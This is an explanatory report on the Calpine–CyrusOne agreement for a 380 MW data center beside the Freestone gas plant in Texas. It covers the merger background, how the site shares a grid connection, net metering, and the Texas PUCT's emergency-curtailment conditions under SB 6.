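# The Constellation and CyrusOne agreement for a 380 MW data center at the Freestone gas plant in Texas

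## What was agreed, and between whom

On 9 February 2026, the American power company Constellation announced that Calpine, which it had bought a month earlier, had signed a 380-megawatt (MW) agreement with the developer CyrusOne for a new data center in Freestone County, Texas. The site is next to the Freestone Energy Center, a gas-fired power plant that Calpine owns about 80 miles southeast of Dallas. A further agreement covers a second phase of the same size. CyrusOne broke ground on 4 June 2026, according to its statement in the Freestone County Times' *Breaking Ground at New AI Data Center* (2026).

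Placing a large electricity user next to a power plant is called co-location. Its main attraction is speed, because a new data center can wait a long time for its own grid connection, while an operating plant already has one.

### Megawatts, and who runs the Texas grid

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which something makes or uses electricity, and 1,000 MW make one gigawatt (GW). When it completed the Calpine purchase, Constellation (2026) said the combined fleet had 55 GW of capacity, enough for 27 million homes. At that ratio, 380 MW corresponds to about 187,000 homes. The data center would probably use more electricity than that many homes. The ratio allows about 2 kilowatts of capacity per home, but no fleet runs at full capacity all year, so the average home uses less than that, whereas servers run day and night.

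A customer's energy use is measured in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is one megawatt sustained for one hour, so a site drawing 380 MW continuously would use about 3.3 million megawatt-hours in a year. A contract figure in megawatts describes the size of a supply or connection but does not specify how much energy the customer must buy.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the wholesale power market for most of the state. It balances supply and demand from minute to minute and studies requests from large new users, but it owns no plants or power lines. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), a state regulator, oversees ERCOT. A 2025 law required PUCT approval for the Freestone arrangement, which the commission gave in May 2026, according to the site's *CyrusOne* entry in Baxtel, a data center directory.

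Calpine is a merchant power producer, which means it builds or buys plants at its own risk and sells the electricity at market prices or under contracts it negotiates with utilities, retailers and large customers. Unlike a traditional regulated utility, it has no captive households whose bills guarantee a return on its plants. It therefore has a reason to look for customers who will pay for things besides electricity, such as land beside a plant and a grid connection.

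### Constellation and Calpine

Constellation, based in Baltimore, was once the generation arm of the utility group Exelon. It is the largest nuclear operator in the United States and also sells electricity at retail. Before it bought Calpine, it was a fairly small owner of plants in Texas. The Justice Department counted about 5,000 MW under its control in ERCOT, compared with about 9,000 MW for Calpine. Calpine, a Houston company, generates more electricity from natural gas and from geothermal heat than any other company in the country.

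Published prices for Constellation's purchase of Calpine differ because they measure different things. In January 2025, Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Calpine, described the terms as 50 million Constellation shares and $4.5 billion in cash, together worth about $16.4 billion, plus about $12.7 billion of Calpine's net debt. The often-quoted $26.6 billion includes the debt and allows for expected cash. The deal closed on 7 January 2026, when the investment firm Energy Capital Partners and its fellow owners handed Calpine over. By then, Constellation's shares had risen from the $238 implied by the January 2025 terms to about $355. Constellation (2026) therefore valued the shares and cash at $21.8 billion in its second-quarter accounts. It also took on $12.6 billion of debt.

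Regulators let the merger through on condition that the companies sell plants. The Justice Department's worry was that an owner of many plants can profit by holding one of them back: the market price rises, and the rest of the fleet earns more. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate wholesale power, had already required the sale of four plants with nearly 3,550 MW between them, Utility Dive reported. All four lie in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic. The Justice Department and the Texas attorney general then added three assets:

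- York 2, an 828 MW plant in Pennsylvania;
- the Jack A. Fusco plant near Houston, at 609 MW;
- Calpine's minority stake in the Gregory plant near Corpus Christi.

The department speaks of six plants because it counts York 1 and York 2 as one.

Constellation disposed of the Gregory stake in January 2026. The investment company LS Power agreed to pay $860 million for the Fusco plant, since renamed Brazos Valley, and $5.0 billion for the five eastern plants, both before closing adjustments. It completed the first purchase in October and announced the completion of the second on 25 November, according to Power Online's *LS Power Completes Acquisition Of 4.4 GW Natural Gas Generation Assets* (2026). Freestone was never among the plants to be sold and is part of the roughly 23 GW of Calpine capacity that Constellation keeps.

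### CyrusOne

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A developer finds the land, secures the power and puts up the building, then usually leases the space to other companies for their computing. The power agreement may therefore name the developer rather than the company whose computers will use the electricity.

CyrusOne, based in Dallas, owns and operates more than 60 data centers in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its backers are the investment firm KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners, a part of BlackRock, as reported in Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ CyrusOne Partners With Houston’s Calpine to Build $1.2B Data Center Campus*. It describes its customers as "hyperscale and enterprise companies". Hyperscale is the trade's word for the biggest cloud and AI operators, which may take a whole building or campus,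 while enterprise customers are ordinary businesses with smaller needs. (CyrusOne also advertises "colocation", by which the industry means several customers renting space in one data center. That has nothing to do with siting a data center beside a power plant.)

In Texas, CyrusOne includes electricity in what it offers tenants. Data Center Frontier's *CyrusOne Hones AI-Era Data Center Strategy for Power, Pace, and Reliability* describes how the company first secures power, land and a grid connection, then builds in phases as demand appears. CyrusOne had already taken this approach with Calpine in 2025 at the Thad Hill Energy Center in Bosque County.

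### The wording of the announcement

Constellation (2026) announced in February that Calpine had signed a 380 MW agreement with CyrusOne "to connect and serve" a new data center adjacent to the Freestone plant. The seller is Calpine, not its parent, Constellation. "Connect" refers to the physical link, and "serve" is a general word for supplying a customer. Constellation does not define the 380 MW, which could be the most the site may draw at any moment or the amount of supply CyrusOne has reserved.

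CyrusOne receives "access to power, grid connectivity and site infrastructure". Only the first item concerns electricity itself, and it is described only as access. Constellation places the project under Powered Land, its name for a package of generation, land and grid access for large customers.

Several outlets reported the deal as a power purchase agreement, a contract in which a buyer commits to take electricity from a generator for a set period on set price terms. EnergyTech's *Constellation, Calpine Developing Co-located Gas-Fired Power for Texas Data Center* counts it as the third such agreement between the two companies. Constellation does not use the term for Freestone, although in the same second-quarter accounts it uses it for a 20-year agreement under which Microsoft will buy the output of a restarted nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Freestone contract may well include a sale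 of electricity, but the announcement does not establish that. Baxtel's directory entry lists the Navarro County Electric Cooperative as the site's utility, which is a further reason for caution about who sells the power.

The claim that CyrusOne has bought "dedicated output" has even weaker support. It comes from an investor summary, Rallies' *Constellation Seals Long-Term Power Deal for CyrusOne Data Center at Freestone*, which also describes the contract as long-term and multi-year. Constellation did not give the contract's length or promise CyrusOne any share of the plant's output. In its release, Constellation places the data center next to the plant but does not state that the plant alone will supply it. The company also commits to electricity continuing "to flow to the regional grid", which is evidence against the claim.

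The companies also commit to "ensuring reliability for all customers and communities". Both commitments are the companies' own assertions. The release does not explain how the plant will supply the grid and the data center at the same time, or what happens when power is short.

EnergyTech also wrote that Calpine expected Freestone to begin generating by the summer of 2026, but Constellation calls the plant "existing". Its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, presented the use of existing infrastructure and grid connections as the point of the deal. The announced project adds electricity demand but no generating capacity. Power Magazine's *Constellation, CyrusOne Announce Deal for Texas Data Center* (2026), which puts the power station at 1,036 MW, makes a similar mistake when it describes the second phase's 380 MW of demand as capacity coming online.

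### The second phase and the 1,100 MW

For Phase 2, Constellation reports that Calpine has "entered into an exclusive agreement" to provide the same package for an additional 380 MW. The release does not specify whom the exclusivity binds. Calpine may have promised not to offer the site and grid access to anyone else, or CyrusOne may have promised not to use another supplier for the second phase, or both. The release also gives no date or conditions for the phase.

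The announcement supports only the term "exclusive agreement" for the second phase. Converge Digest's *CyrusOne Secures Over 1.1 GW of Power Capacity in Texas with Constellation* called it an "exclusive option", which would give CyrusOne the right to go ahead without the duty to do so. A developer might plausibly want that arrangement, but nothing in the announcement supports it. Oladimeji (2026) also misreported the timing in *CyrusOne Begins Construction on 380MW Data Center in Texas*, writing in June that the companies signed the second agreement later, although Constellation announced both on the same day.

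How firm Phase 2 is makes a large difference to the headline figure. Constellation put "over 1100 MW under contract for CyrusOne data centers in Texas" above the release. The sum behind it is 380 MW for the first phase at Freestone, 380 MW for the second and 400 MW at Thad Hill:

380 + 380 + 400 = 1,160 MW

The headline figure of 1,160 MW includes Phase 2, without which the total is 780 MW. Constellation therefore counts the exclusive agreement as capacity "under contract", like the agreement for the first phase, although it describes the two differently a few lines later. The release does not show that the two commitments are equally firm.

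### What the companies kept back

The announcement does not give a price, contract length, tenant or start date for service, or mention penalties if the power or the data center is late. Constellation's shares still rose as much as 4% that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Constellation Energy Rises After CyrusOne Texas Freestone Deal* (2026). The company held no earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, where analysts could have asked about the terms. Its written results of 24 February repeated the size of the two phases, according to New Project Media's *Constellation skips call; touts nuclear and Calpine data center deals* (2026), but added no commercial detail.

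Later disclosures give much more detail about the buildings than about the contract. In August, *CyrusOne Files Plans for Three-Building, $1.5bn Data Center Campus in Fairfield, Texas* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported plans for three buildings at a cost of $1.5 billion, two of them already under construction. CyrusOne sought land across the road for the second phase. *Concerns Raised & Addressed Regarding Data Center Construction in Freestone County* (Schaefer, 2026) described the purchase of 218.1 acres from several local owners, which was still in progress in June.

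The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a 306,216-square-foot interior fit-out for one of the buildings, DFW20B, with an estimated cost of $100 million and a schedule of 23 August 2026 to 23 August 2027. Baxtel gives 2027 as CyrusOne's target for finishing all three buildings. These construction schedules don't show when Calpine must deliver 380 MW. Tenants may also install their equipment gradually, so the site could draw far less than that at first.

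The tenant is unknown. The registration for DFW20B shows only that the tenant is not paying for the fit-out. CyrusOne answers the question of who the tenant is on its *Data Centers* page about the Freestone project with "We cannot disclose details about our customers". This leaves open whether CyrusOne has already leased the buildings or is building them expecting to find a customer.

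## How the gas plant and the data center share a grid connection

The Freestone Energy Center can produce about 1,030 MW on a summer day, and the data center's two phases together would use 760 MW at full load. CyrusOne can therefore draw its power on the plant's side of the grid connection, while the plant sends its surplus to the grid over its existing lines. When the plant produces less than the data center uses, the same lines supply the difference from the grid.

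### The Freestone Energy Center

The plant occupies about 506 acres near Fairfield and has run since the summer of 2002. Calpine describes it as "two largely independent power blocks". Each block has two gas turbines and one steam turbine.

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot expanding mixture to spin a shaft that turns a generator. In a combined-cycle plant such as Freestone, the hot exhaust then boils water in a heat recovery steam generator, and the steam drives another turbine. According to a Calpine statement carried in World of Renewables' *Calpine remains the majority owner of the combined-cycle, natural gas-fired plant*, this design burns about 40% less gas per megawatt-hour than an older plant.

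GridInfo's *Freestone Energy Center*, a directory page with data on each generator, lists the following capacities. The block and plant rows are sums.

| | Summer (MW) | Winter (MW) | Minimum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four gas turbines | 167 | 179 | 90 |
| Each of two steam turbines | 182 | 189.6 | 80 |
| One block | 516 | 547.6 | 260 |
| Whole plant | 1,032 | 1,095.2 | 520 |

Winter capacity is higher because cold air is denser, so a gas turbine takes in more of it. Most press reports use 1,036 MW, the sum of the manufacturers' ratings.

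Freestone rarely runs at full capacity for long. GridInfo lists its yearly output as 6.0 million megawatt-hours, an average of 685 MW. Infrasure's *Freestone Energy Center* gives about 6.5 million, an average of about 740 MW, probably for a different year. A merchant plant doesn't profit from running when the market price is below its fuel cost, and every plant stops for maintenance.

Calpine owns three quarters of the plant. In December 2010 it sold the other quarter to Rayburn Country Electric Cooperative, which supplies five rural electricity cooperatives, according to Calpine. Rayburn bought an "undivided interest", so it owns 25% of every turbine rather than one particular turbine. Calpine's share of the summer capacity is therefore 774 MW, only slightly more than the two phases of the data center would need.

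Another Calpine gas plant, Pin Oak Creek, is 0.3 miles away, and some accounts confuse the two. It is a peaking plant, designed to run mainly when demand is high. Calpine began developing it in 2023 as an expansion of Freestone. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan To 460 MW Natural Gas* (2025) listed its size as 460 MW and its expected date of first power as before the summer of 2026. EnergyTech's mistaken start date for Freestone probably comes from this project. Global Energy Monitor's *Freestone energy center* likewise lists the new turbines as units 5 and 6 of the old plant.

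The newer plant, Pin Oak Creek, does not seem to be part of the arrangement with CyrusOne. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) says the arrangement the PUCT approved in May pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant with a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. The 1,099 MW figure is within 4 MW of the old plant's winter capacity. Including Pin Oak Creek would raise it to about 1,550 MW.

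### From the turbines to the servers

Each turbine turns a generator, and a transformer raises the voltage to that of the transmission lines. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. The electricity then enters the switchyard, a fenced area of conductors and circuit breakers where the generators' output comes together. Operators can use the breakers to isolate a faulty machine or line and keep the rest running.

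At an ordinary plant, all the power that leaves the switchyard goes to the grid. Co-location adds a branch to the data center, where a substation brings the voltage back down and cables carry the power to the servers and cooling equipment. If the supply fails, batteries typically keep the servers running until backup generators start. Operators who cannot tolerate interruptions often install more backup than they expect to need. *Co-Located Load & Generation in ERCOT* (Moorty, 2025) gives the example of a 400 MW data center with 500 MW of backup.

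The point of interconnection lies between the switchyard and the public transmission lines. At Freestone these are 345-kilovolt lines owned, according to GridInfo, by Oncor, the regulated company that runs many of the power lines in North Texas. The transmission company installs and reads a settlement meter at the point of interconnection. The meter measures electricity that crosses this point in either direction, but not electricity that goes from the turbines to the data center without crossing it, which is why the industry calls this kind of supply "behind the meter".

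The shared grid connection is the physical basis for net metering. ERCOT treats the plant and the data center as one site, which it calls a private use network, and settles accounts on the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. Calpine and CyrusOne can install more meters inside the site to work out what they owe each other.

According to Moorty, a market designer at ERCOT, the netting runs over intervals of 15 minutes. Suppose that both phases are at full load and the plant exports 272 MW for ten minutes. Then one block fails, and the site has to import 244 MW for the remaining five:

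272 MW × 10/60 h − 244 MW × 5/60 h = 45.3 − 20.3 = 25 MWh

ERCOT would treat the site as a seller of 25 megawatt-hours for those 15 minutes, even though it was drawing power from the grid at the end. A short failure can be averaged out in the accounts this way, but grid operators still need other plants to make up the missing power within seconds.

Netting also limits what Calpine can sell. Under the rules Moorty described in March 2025, a generator in a private use network may offer the market only the capacity left after serving all the load on its site. With both phases at full load, Freestone could offer 272 MW in summer instead of 1,032 MW. The generator must also agree on its plans with the data center and send ERCOT an hourly forecast of its surplus for the next seven days.

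According to an opinion article in RTO Insider, ERCOT's rules forbid netting except in particular electrical configurations, so a power plant and a data center do not qualify just by being next to each other. The conditions concern the switchyard they share, the position of the meters and any other connections to the grid.

### An ordinary connection and an island

Co-location changes where the data center connects to the grid, which equipment it needs and how ERCOT measures its electricity use, but it doesn't change total supply and demand in Texas. If CyrusOne had built on a site with no power plant next to it, the data center would have its own point of interconnection and its own settlement meter, which would measure all the electricity it used. Freestone would still send its whole output to the grid through a separate meter.

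A data center can also run without the grid, at least for a time. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*, reports on a plant that will start in 2027 as an "islanded" resource and may connect to the grid later. An islanded plant must match the data center's electricity use from moment to moment, and its owner has to build spare generators because there is no outside supply if one breaks down. At the Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle, the developer Crusoe plans 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case*.

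Another part of Goodnight is closer to the Freestone model because it shares a point of interconnection with a wind farm. Construction Dive reports that the two data centers planned there total about 525 MW and the wind farm 265.5 MW. Even with the wind farm at full output, the data centers would need about 260 MW from the grid at full load. Freestone, by contrast, can cover its data center's whole demand as long as enough of its turbines are running.

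### What the documents establish about the layout

According to ERCOT's summary, the arrangement is net metering, which ERCOT defines as drawing energy directly from a plant behind the point of interconnection. ERCOT gives the data center's size as 760 MW, so the approved arrangement covers both phases. Constellation's February release does not describe the wiring.

The Phase 2 land that Schaefer described is across the road from the plant, so that phase can share the plant's connection only if a power line or cable crosses the road.

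The rest of this description is inferred from how such sites usually work. A branch from the plant's switchyard is the obvious way to supply the data center, but neither Constellation's release nor ERCOT's summary specifies where the branch begins, its voltage, or whether each phase gets its own. They also don't give the size of the backup generators or specify whether the data center can take power from both blocks of the plant, which matters in an outage. The balance below assumes that it can.

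Baxtel lists the Navarro County Electric Cooperative as the site's utility, which could mean that the cooperative has a retail role or supplies a small amount of power to the construction site. The listing is weak evidence for a second large connection, especially since ERCOT limits such connections where it allows netting.

### The power balance

The sum for any moment is simple:

net export = plant output − data center use

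The result is positive when the site supplies power to the grid and negative when it draws power from the grid. The table uses the plant's summer capacity and assumes the data center is at full load.

| Plant | Output (MW) | Net export with Phase 1, 380 MW | Net export with both phases, 760 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units running | 1,032 | +652 | +272 |
| One gas turbine out | about 774 | about +394 | about +14 |
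| One block out | 516 | +136 | −244 |
| Whole plant out | 0 | −380 | −760 |

Losing a gas turbine reduces the plant's output by more than the turbine's own 167 MW, because the steam produced from its exhaust is also lost. If the steam turbine in that block falls to half its output, the plant loses another 91 MW, for a total of 258 MW, or a quarter of its capacity. That leaves 774 MW. A steam turbine usually works less efficiently at half load, so the true output may be slightly lower, which would be enough to eliminate the 14 MW margin. In winter the margin would be about 61 MW.

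If a steam turbine fails instead, the plant loses 182 MW, provided the two gas turbines in its block can keep running without it. The site would still export about 90 MW with both phases of the data center at full load.

With Phase 1 alone, the site draws from the grid only when the plant's output falls below 380 MW. One block can supply more than that, so Calpine could shut the other for weeks of maintenance and still export power. With both phases, the threshold is 760 MW, which is nearly three-quarters of the plant's summer capacity and far more than one block can supply. Phase 2 therefore makes the data center much more dependent on a grid connection that can import power as well as export it.

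The site could need grid power even without a breakdown at the plant. At the plant's recent average output of 685 MW, the site would export 305 MW with Phase 1 but would need 75 MW from the grid with both phases. If Calpine ran all six units at their combined minimum of 520 MW, the shortfall with both phases would be 240 MW. Calpine may well raise Freestone's output once it has a large customer next door. It may also prefer to turn the plant down when grid power is cheap, if the contract allows that.

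A complete plant outage is less likely than the loss of one block, because the two blocks are largely independent. Both could still stop if something they share fails, such as the gas supply. The plant can take up to 12 hours to reach full output from a cold start, according to GridInfo, and during that time the data center would depend on the grid or its own generators. A fault in a shared switchyard would be worse for CyrusOne, since it could cut off the plant and the grid at once and leave only the generators.

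In a grid emergency, ERCOT can order the data center to stop using the plant's power, and the plant's full output then goes to the grid.

These figures cover the whole site, including Rayburn's quarter of the plant. With one gas turbine out, the site would still produce roughly as much power as both phases need, but Calpine's share would be about 580 MW, which is not enough. If Calpine had promised CyrusOne the full amount, it would have to get the difference from Rayburn or the market.

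### Why 380 MW is a maximum

The table shows the data center at peak demand. Engineers have to size cables, transformers and breakers for the highest load they will carry, and ERCOT also classifies large loads by peak demand. After a site starts up, ERCOT monitors its use to ensure it stays below the limit set in the studies. Constellation's 380 MW figure is a maximum, whether it refers to the connection or to reserved supply.

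The data center will normally use less than its 380 MW maximum. Servers draw less power when they have less to do, cooling needs vary with the weather, and operators keep some capacity in reserve. A new building also fills up gradually. For example, if Phase 1 averaged 80% of its maximum, it would use 304 MW, and with the plant at full summer output the site would export an average of 728 MW net instead of 652 MW.

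### What the existing connection saves

Moorty estimates that planning and building new transmission lines takes roughly three to six years in ERCOT and 7.5 to 13 years in markets under federal regulation. A data center takes much less time to build. Large transformers and high-voltage switchgear also cause delays, but a power plant already has both. Moorty considers saving time a more important reason for co-location than lower transmission charges. Data centers can also locate near power plants more easily than factories can, because they need few workers for the amount of power they use.

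The Freestone plant and the data center can share a grid connection partly because the data center does not increase the largest flow the connection must carry. That flow is still the plant's winter export of about 1,095 MW when the data center is idle. The site can import at most 760 MW when the plant is down, and equipment that can carry the larger flow out to the grid can in principle carry the smaller one in.

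The surrounding grid may not be able to deliver 760 MW to Freestone. Power that used to flow out of the site would have to come from other plants, over lines that may already be busy, so a project with an existing connection still has to be studied. Latitude Media reports that until 2022, a generator and a customer that wanted to share a connection only had to register, and that ERCOT then added a transmission study. In *Update on ERCOT Interim Process for Net Metering Arrangement Study Details*, Vegas, Rickerson and Seely (2025) told ERCOT's board that ERCOT staff would also use the existing large-load study process to check transmission security at co-located sites.

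The study determines how much load the grid can serve reliably at that point. That amount may be less than the customer requested until the transmission company upgrades its lines. Moorty also lists a new meter design, a new or amended interconnection agreement, and a new study of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that helps hold the voltage steady.

CyrusOne also needs a new line from the plant, breakers to protect it, a substation with transformers to lower the voltage, and backup generators. Some of the plant's switchgear and transformers may serve both parties, which would save money and waiting time, but Constellation has not said which ones.

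Construction began in June, but it needs little power. Before the servers can draw on the shared connection, ERCOT has to check its computer model of the new load and the live data from the site, and then separately approve switching on the load.

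## State approval and the duty to switch off in emergencies

Calpine needed state permission to net the data center's use against the Freestone plant's output. The Public Utility Commission of Texas granted it in early May 2026, with conditions. The most important condition requires the data center to stop drawing power in a grid emergency, so that everything the plant can produce goes to other customers.

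The requirement comes from SB 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025. The law addresses cases like Freestone, which has supplied the grid since 2002. A data center behind the plant's point of interconnection can use up to 760 MW of its output, and nobody has to build generation to replace it.

### What section 39.169 requires

SB 6 added section 39.169 to the Texas Utilities Code. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*, applies when a new large load wants to net meter with a plant that was already registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator on 1 September 2025. ERCOT has published a list of those plants, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). The 75 MW threshold for a large load comes from another part of SB 6, which covers grid connections more generally.

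The law exempts a plant if its original registration included a large load on the site, or if the customer's parent company held a majority interest in the plant on 1 January 2025. Freestone appears to fit neither exemption. It had run for more than two decades as an ordinary merchant plant, and on that date Calpine belonged to Energy Capital Partners and its fellow owners, not to CyrusOne's backers.

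The procedure has three steps:

1. The plant's owner sends ERCOT a notice of the proposed arrangement.
2. ERCOT studies the effects on the grid. It has 120 days from the day it holds all the information it requires, and it then sends the PUCT its results and any recommendations.
3. The PUCT has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose reasonable conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

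The PUCT's rule also requires a completed large-load interconnection study, or another study in its place, as the power producer Vistra (2026) pointed out in comments to ERCOT. The 180 days can't begin until the developer has that study, so they are only the last part of the process.

The only parties to a case are the PUCT, ERCOT, the utility that connects the site, and the companies in the arrangement, so Freestone County, nearby residents, consumer groups and rival generators have no standing. The utility that serves the site may object for reasonable cause until the commission makes its final decision. The commission must post that decision on its website, leaving out anything confidential or competitively sensitive.

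The commission has discretion over most of the conditions. It may require the customer to cut its power use during certain events, or require the plant to make capacity available. It may also protect other customers from the cost of power lines that the arrangement leaves idle.

Under one compulsory condition, a plant that offered the grid dispatchable capacity before the arrangement must make "at least that amount" available afterwards whenever ERCOT directs it to ahead of an expected emergency. Dispatchable capacity is capacity that an operator can turn up on request, as at a gas plant. The condition therefore applies to Freestone, where Calpine can comply only if the data center stops taking the plant's power.

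Conditions without an end date come up for review at least every five years.

### What ERCOT studies

In September 2025, while the PUCT was still writing its rule, Vegas and colleagues described the scope of ERCOT's study. The study covers transmission security, resource adequacy, and power lines that the arrangement might leave stranded or underused.

Transmission security is the grid's ability to stay within safe limits when a line or plant fails. The local transmission company has normally already examined this in its study of the new load. ERCOT reviews that study and adds to it if the grid has changed significantly since. For example, it may test the area with no solar power.

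To assess resource adequacy, ERCOT calculates the reserve margin, which is the spare generating capacity above expected demand, with and without the new load for each of the next five years. It does this for the hour of highest demand and the hour of highest net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. The calculation assumes that the data center keeps running through those hours, so it measures the harm that curtailment would have to prevent.

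The last part compares the peak load on nearby transmission equipment before and after the change, and identifies any equipment that would no longer be used.

ERCOT's leaders also told their board they would recommend requiring co-located loads to cut their power use before other firm customers, meaning those who have not agreed to interruptions. Calpine and CyrusOne could therefore have known the main burden of approval nearly five months before Constellation announced the Freestone agreement.

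### The standard conditions

The PUCT developed its detailed rule in Project 58479 and had adopted it by early April 2026. The law firm White & Case sets out the standard conditions in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026).

A co-located load must be able to cut all its electricity use within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT. It receives no payment for doing so.

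It also cannot take part in paid demand response, in which ERCOT and the utilities pay some customers to reduce their use when supply is tight, or to stand ready to do so. This service would otherwise be valuable for a data center that can drop hundreds of megawatts. A plausible reason for the ban is that ERCOT would be paying for a cut it can already order for free. But the ban also covers services that ERCOT buys outside emergencies, so it costs CyrusOne more than the emergency duty alone would.

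During an emergency, the site must rely on its own generation. This rules out "bring your own capacity" schemes, in which a data center stays on because a plant or batteries elsewhere offset its demand. The neighboring Pin Oak Creek plant, which entered commercial operation on 30 April 2026 (Constellation, 2026), would be the obvious candidate for such a scheme at Freestone. But the plant seems to lie outside the approved arrangement, so Calpine probably cannot use its output to keep the data center running.

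The parties are financially liable if their arrangement causes a shared transmission asset to carry at least 25% less power than expected. A line expected to carry 800 MW would reach the threshold at 600 MW. This liability is meant to keep other customers from paying for underused lines.

The liability condition could matter at Freestone because, with the data center at full load, the plant's largest summer export would fall by 37% with Phase 1 and by 74% with both phases. Those figures describe the flow at the point of interconnection. The surrounding 345-kilovolt lines also carry power from elsewhere, so the figures don't show that any particular line would reach the threshold.

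CyrusOne has accepted, at least in public, the duty to switch off in emergencies. In its *PGRR Comments* (2026), sent to ERCOT in April about the joint study called Batch Zero, the company described curtailment as a condition of an "expedited process" for co-located loads. Having committed money in reliance on SB 6, it objected to delays in that process but not to switching off.

In the same comments, CyrusOne argued that net metering does not materially change a generator's impact on the transmission system. The argument is convincing for exports but less so for imports, which could reach 760 MW at Freestone when the plant is down.

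### The Freestone approval

Constellation disclosed the approval in its first-quarter results on Monday 11 May 2026. Constellation wrote that the PUCT had approved the net metering application "subject to conditions", but did not list the conditions or give a docket number or filing date. On the earnings call that morning, Dominguez told analysts that the approval had come "last week", according to TickerTrends' *CEG Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

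The most likely date is Thursday 7 May. ERCOT's calendar page *PUCT Meeting* (2026) lists a commission meeting on that day and no other that week. However, the calendar is incomplete, because it omits 23 April, when the commission approved a similar arrangement at the Goodnight wind farm.

The legal deadlines give rough dates for the earlier steps. If the commission decided on 7 May and met its 60-day deadline, it received ERCOT's results no earlier than 8 March. If ERCOT also met its 120-day deadline, it had all the information it needed no earlier than 8 November 2025. Calpine may have applied before then, since the 120 days do not begin until the application is complete. On these assumptions, Constellation announced the agreement on 9 February, before the commission had received ERCOT's study and about three months before the companies had permission to net meter.

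The approval covers the full 760 MW that ERCOT lists, so the state has cleared Phase 2 before the companies have shown a firm commitment to build it. CyrusOne presumably won't need a second approval under section 39.169 if it builds Phase 2 at the planned size.

ERCOT's summary confirms the central condition, which is that the data center must reduce its electricity use or switch to another supply in an emergency. The statute and the PUCT's rule indicate the other conditions.

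| Condition | Basis for applying it to Freestone |
|---|---|
| Data center cuts its use or switches supply in an emergency | ERCOT's summary of the approval |
| Plant makes its earlier dispatchable capacity available | Compulsory under section 39.169 |
| Review at least every five years, unless the conditions have an end date | Section 39.169 |
| Full curtailment within 30 minutes, without payment | PUCT rule, and both Goodnight orders |
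| No paid demand response | PUCT rule, and the July Goodnight order |
| Liability for underused transmission assets | PUCT rule, if the arrangement causes any |

The last three rows are fairly safe inferences, because the commission applied the 30-minute requirement both before and after its Freestone decision. It could still have adjusted the details, as it did in July.

Dominguez called the approval "an important signal to the market". He said many people had expected SB 6 to hold back data centers in Texas, but argued that deals had come forward once the requirements were clear. ERCOT's count supports a weaker version of his claim, since by the end of May the PUCT had approved two arrangements with existing generators and was considering three more applications.

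At the time of the call, the substation that will supply the data center was under construction. Dominguez expected power to reach it in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### The Goodnight wind farm cases

The July 2026 order that White & Case describes as the first net metering case under SB 6 was at least the third approval. The PUCT voted 5–0 on 23 April to let a data center draw power directly from the Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). One regulator called that arrangement the "first of its kind" on the state's main grid. White & Case's own footnotes give the same date for the April order, in Docket 58881. The PUCT approved the Freestone arrangement about two weeks after the Goodnight vote.

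The July order, in Docket 59220, concerned a different data center, at Goodnight. Construction Dive dates it to 23 July and White & Case to 24 July. Wilden (2026) presented it in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* as a possible early template for other large loads, although the Freestone approval was by then more than two months old. The new element in the July order was a ruling on the disputed question of whether a site can ever have to curtail more load than its generator can produce.

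Crusoe planned two data centers behind the 265.5 MW wind farm's point of interconnection, the 265 MW Load One and the 260 MW Load Two, with Google as a partner in Load Two. In March 2026, Crusoe transferred the Load Two assets to Ensign Infrastructure. The April order had already imposed a 30-minute curtailment duty of 265.5 MW on Load One. ERCOT recommended that Load Two also be required to curtail in full, for a total of 525.5 MW, almost twice the wind farm's capacity.

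Crusoe, Ensign and the wind farm's owner objected that this was double-counting. In their view, section 39.169 exists to make up for generation that an arrangement takes from the grid. The wind farm could never have supplied more than 265.5 MW, and Load One's duty already covered that amount. They also complained that ERCOT had not considered whether Load One might already be off, or what else might be happening behind the meter at the time.

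The commission rejected the argument because of the way power flows at a shared connection. Suppose that the wind farm is at full output and Load One has switched off, but Load Two is still running:

265.5 MW − 260 MW = 5.5 MW

Only 5.5 MW reaches the grid, because Load Two uses the rest. In a lighter wind, the site would import power during an emergency. The wind farm's whole output reaches the grid only if both data centers switch off.

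ERCOT also worried that the developers' rule would encourage companies to pair large data centers with small generators. If the curtailment duty stopped at the generator's capacity, a company could place a 1,000 MW data center behind a 50 MW generator and have to cut only 50 MW. ERCOT was handling more than 233 GW of large-load applications, so even a few such sites could have mattered.

The developers had a point about the wider grid. If Load Two had its own connection a few miles away, it would put the same 260 MW of demand on the Texas system but would not face this duty. The duty is therefore a condition of using an existing plant's connection as well as a way to replace lost generation.

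Crusoe argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission similarly treated this as a commercial risk that developers accept voluntarily in exchange for a faster connection.

The developers won one concession, which requires ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". They lost on demand response, where Ensign had argued that the ban would deprive ERCOT of controllable loads just when the grid was under stress. Construction Dive reported that ERCOT can also require a physical disconnection at the breaker if necessary.

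The order binds current and future owners. Between 36 and 60 months after the order is issued, the wind farm's owner and Ensign must ask the commission whether the conditions should continue. ERCOT found no stranded or underused transmission assets, so the question of liability did not arise.

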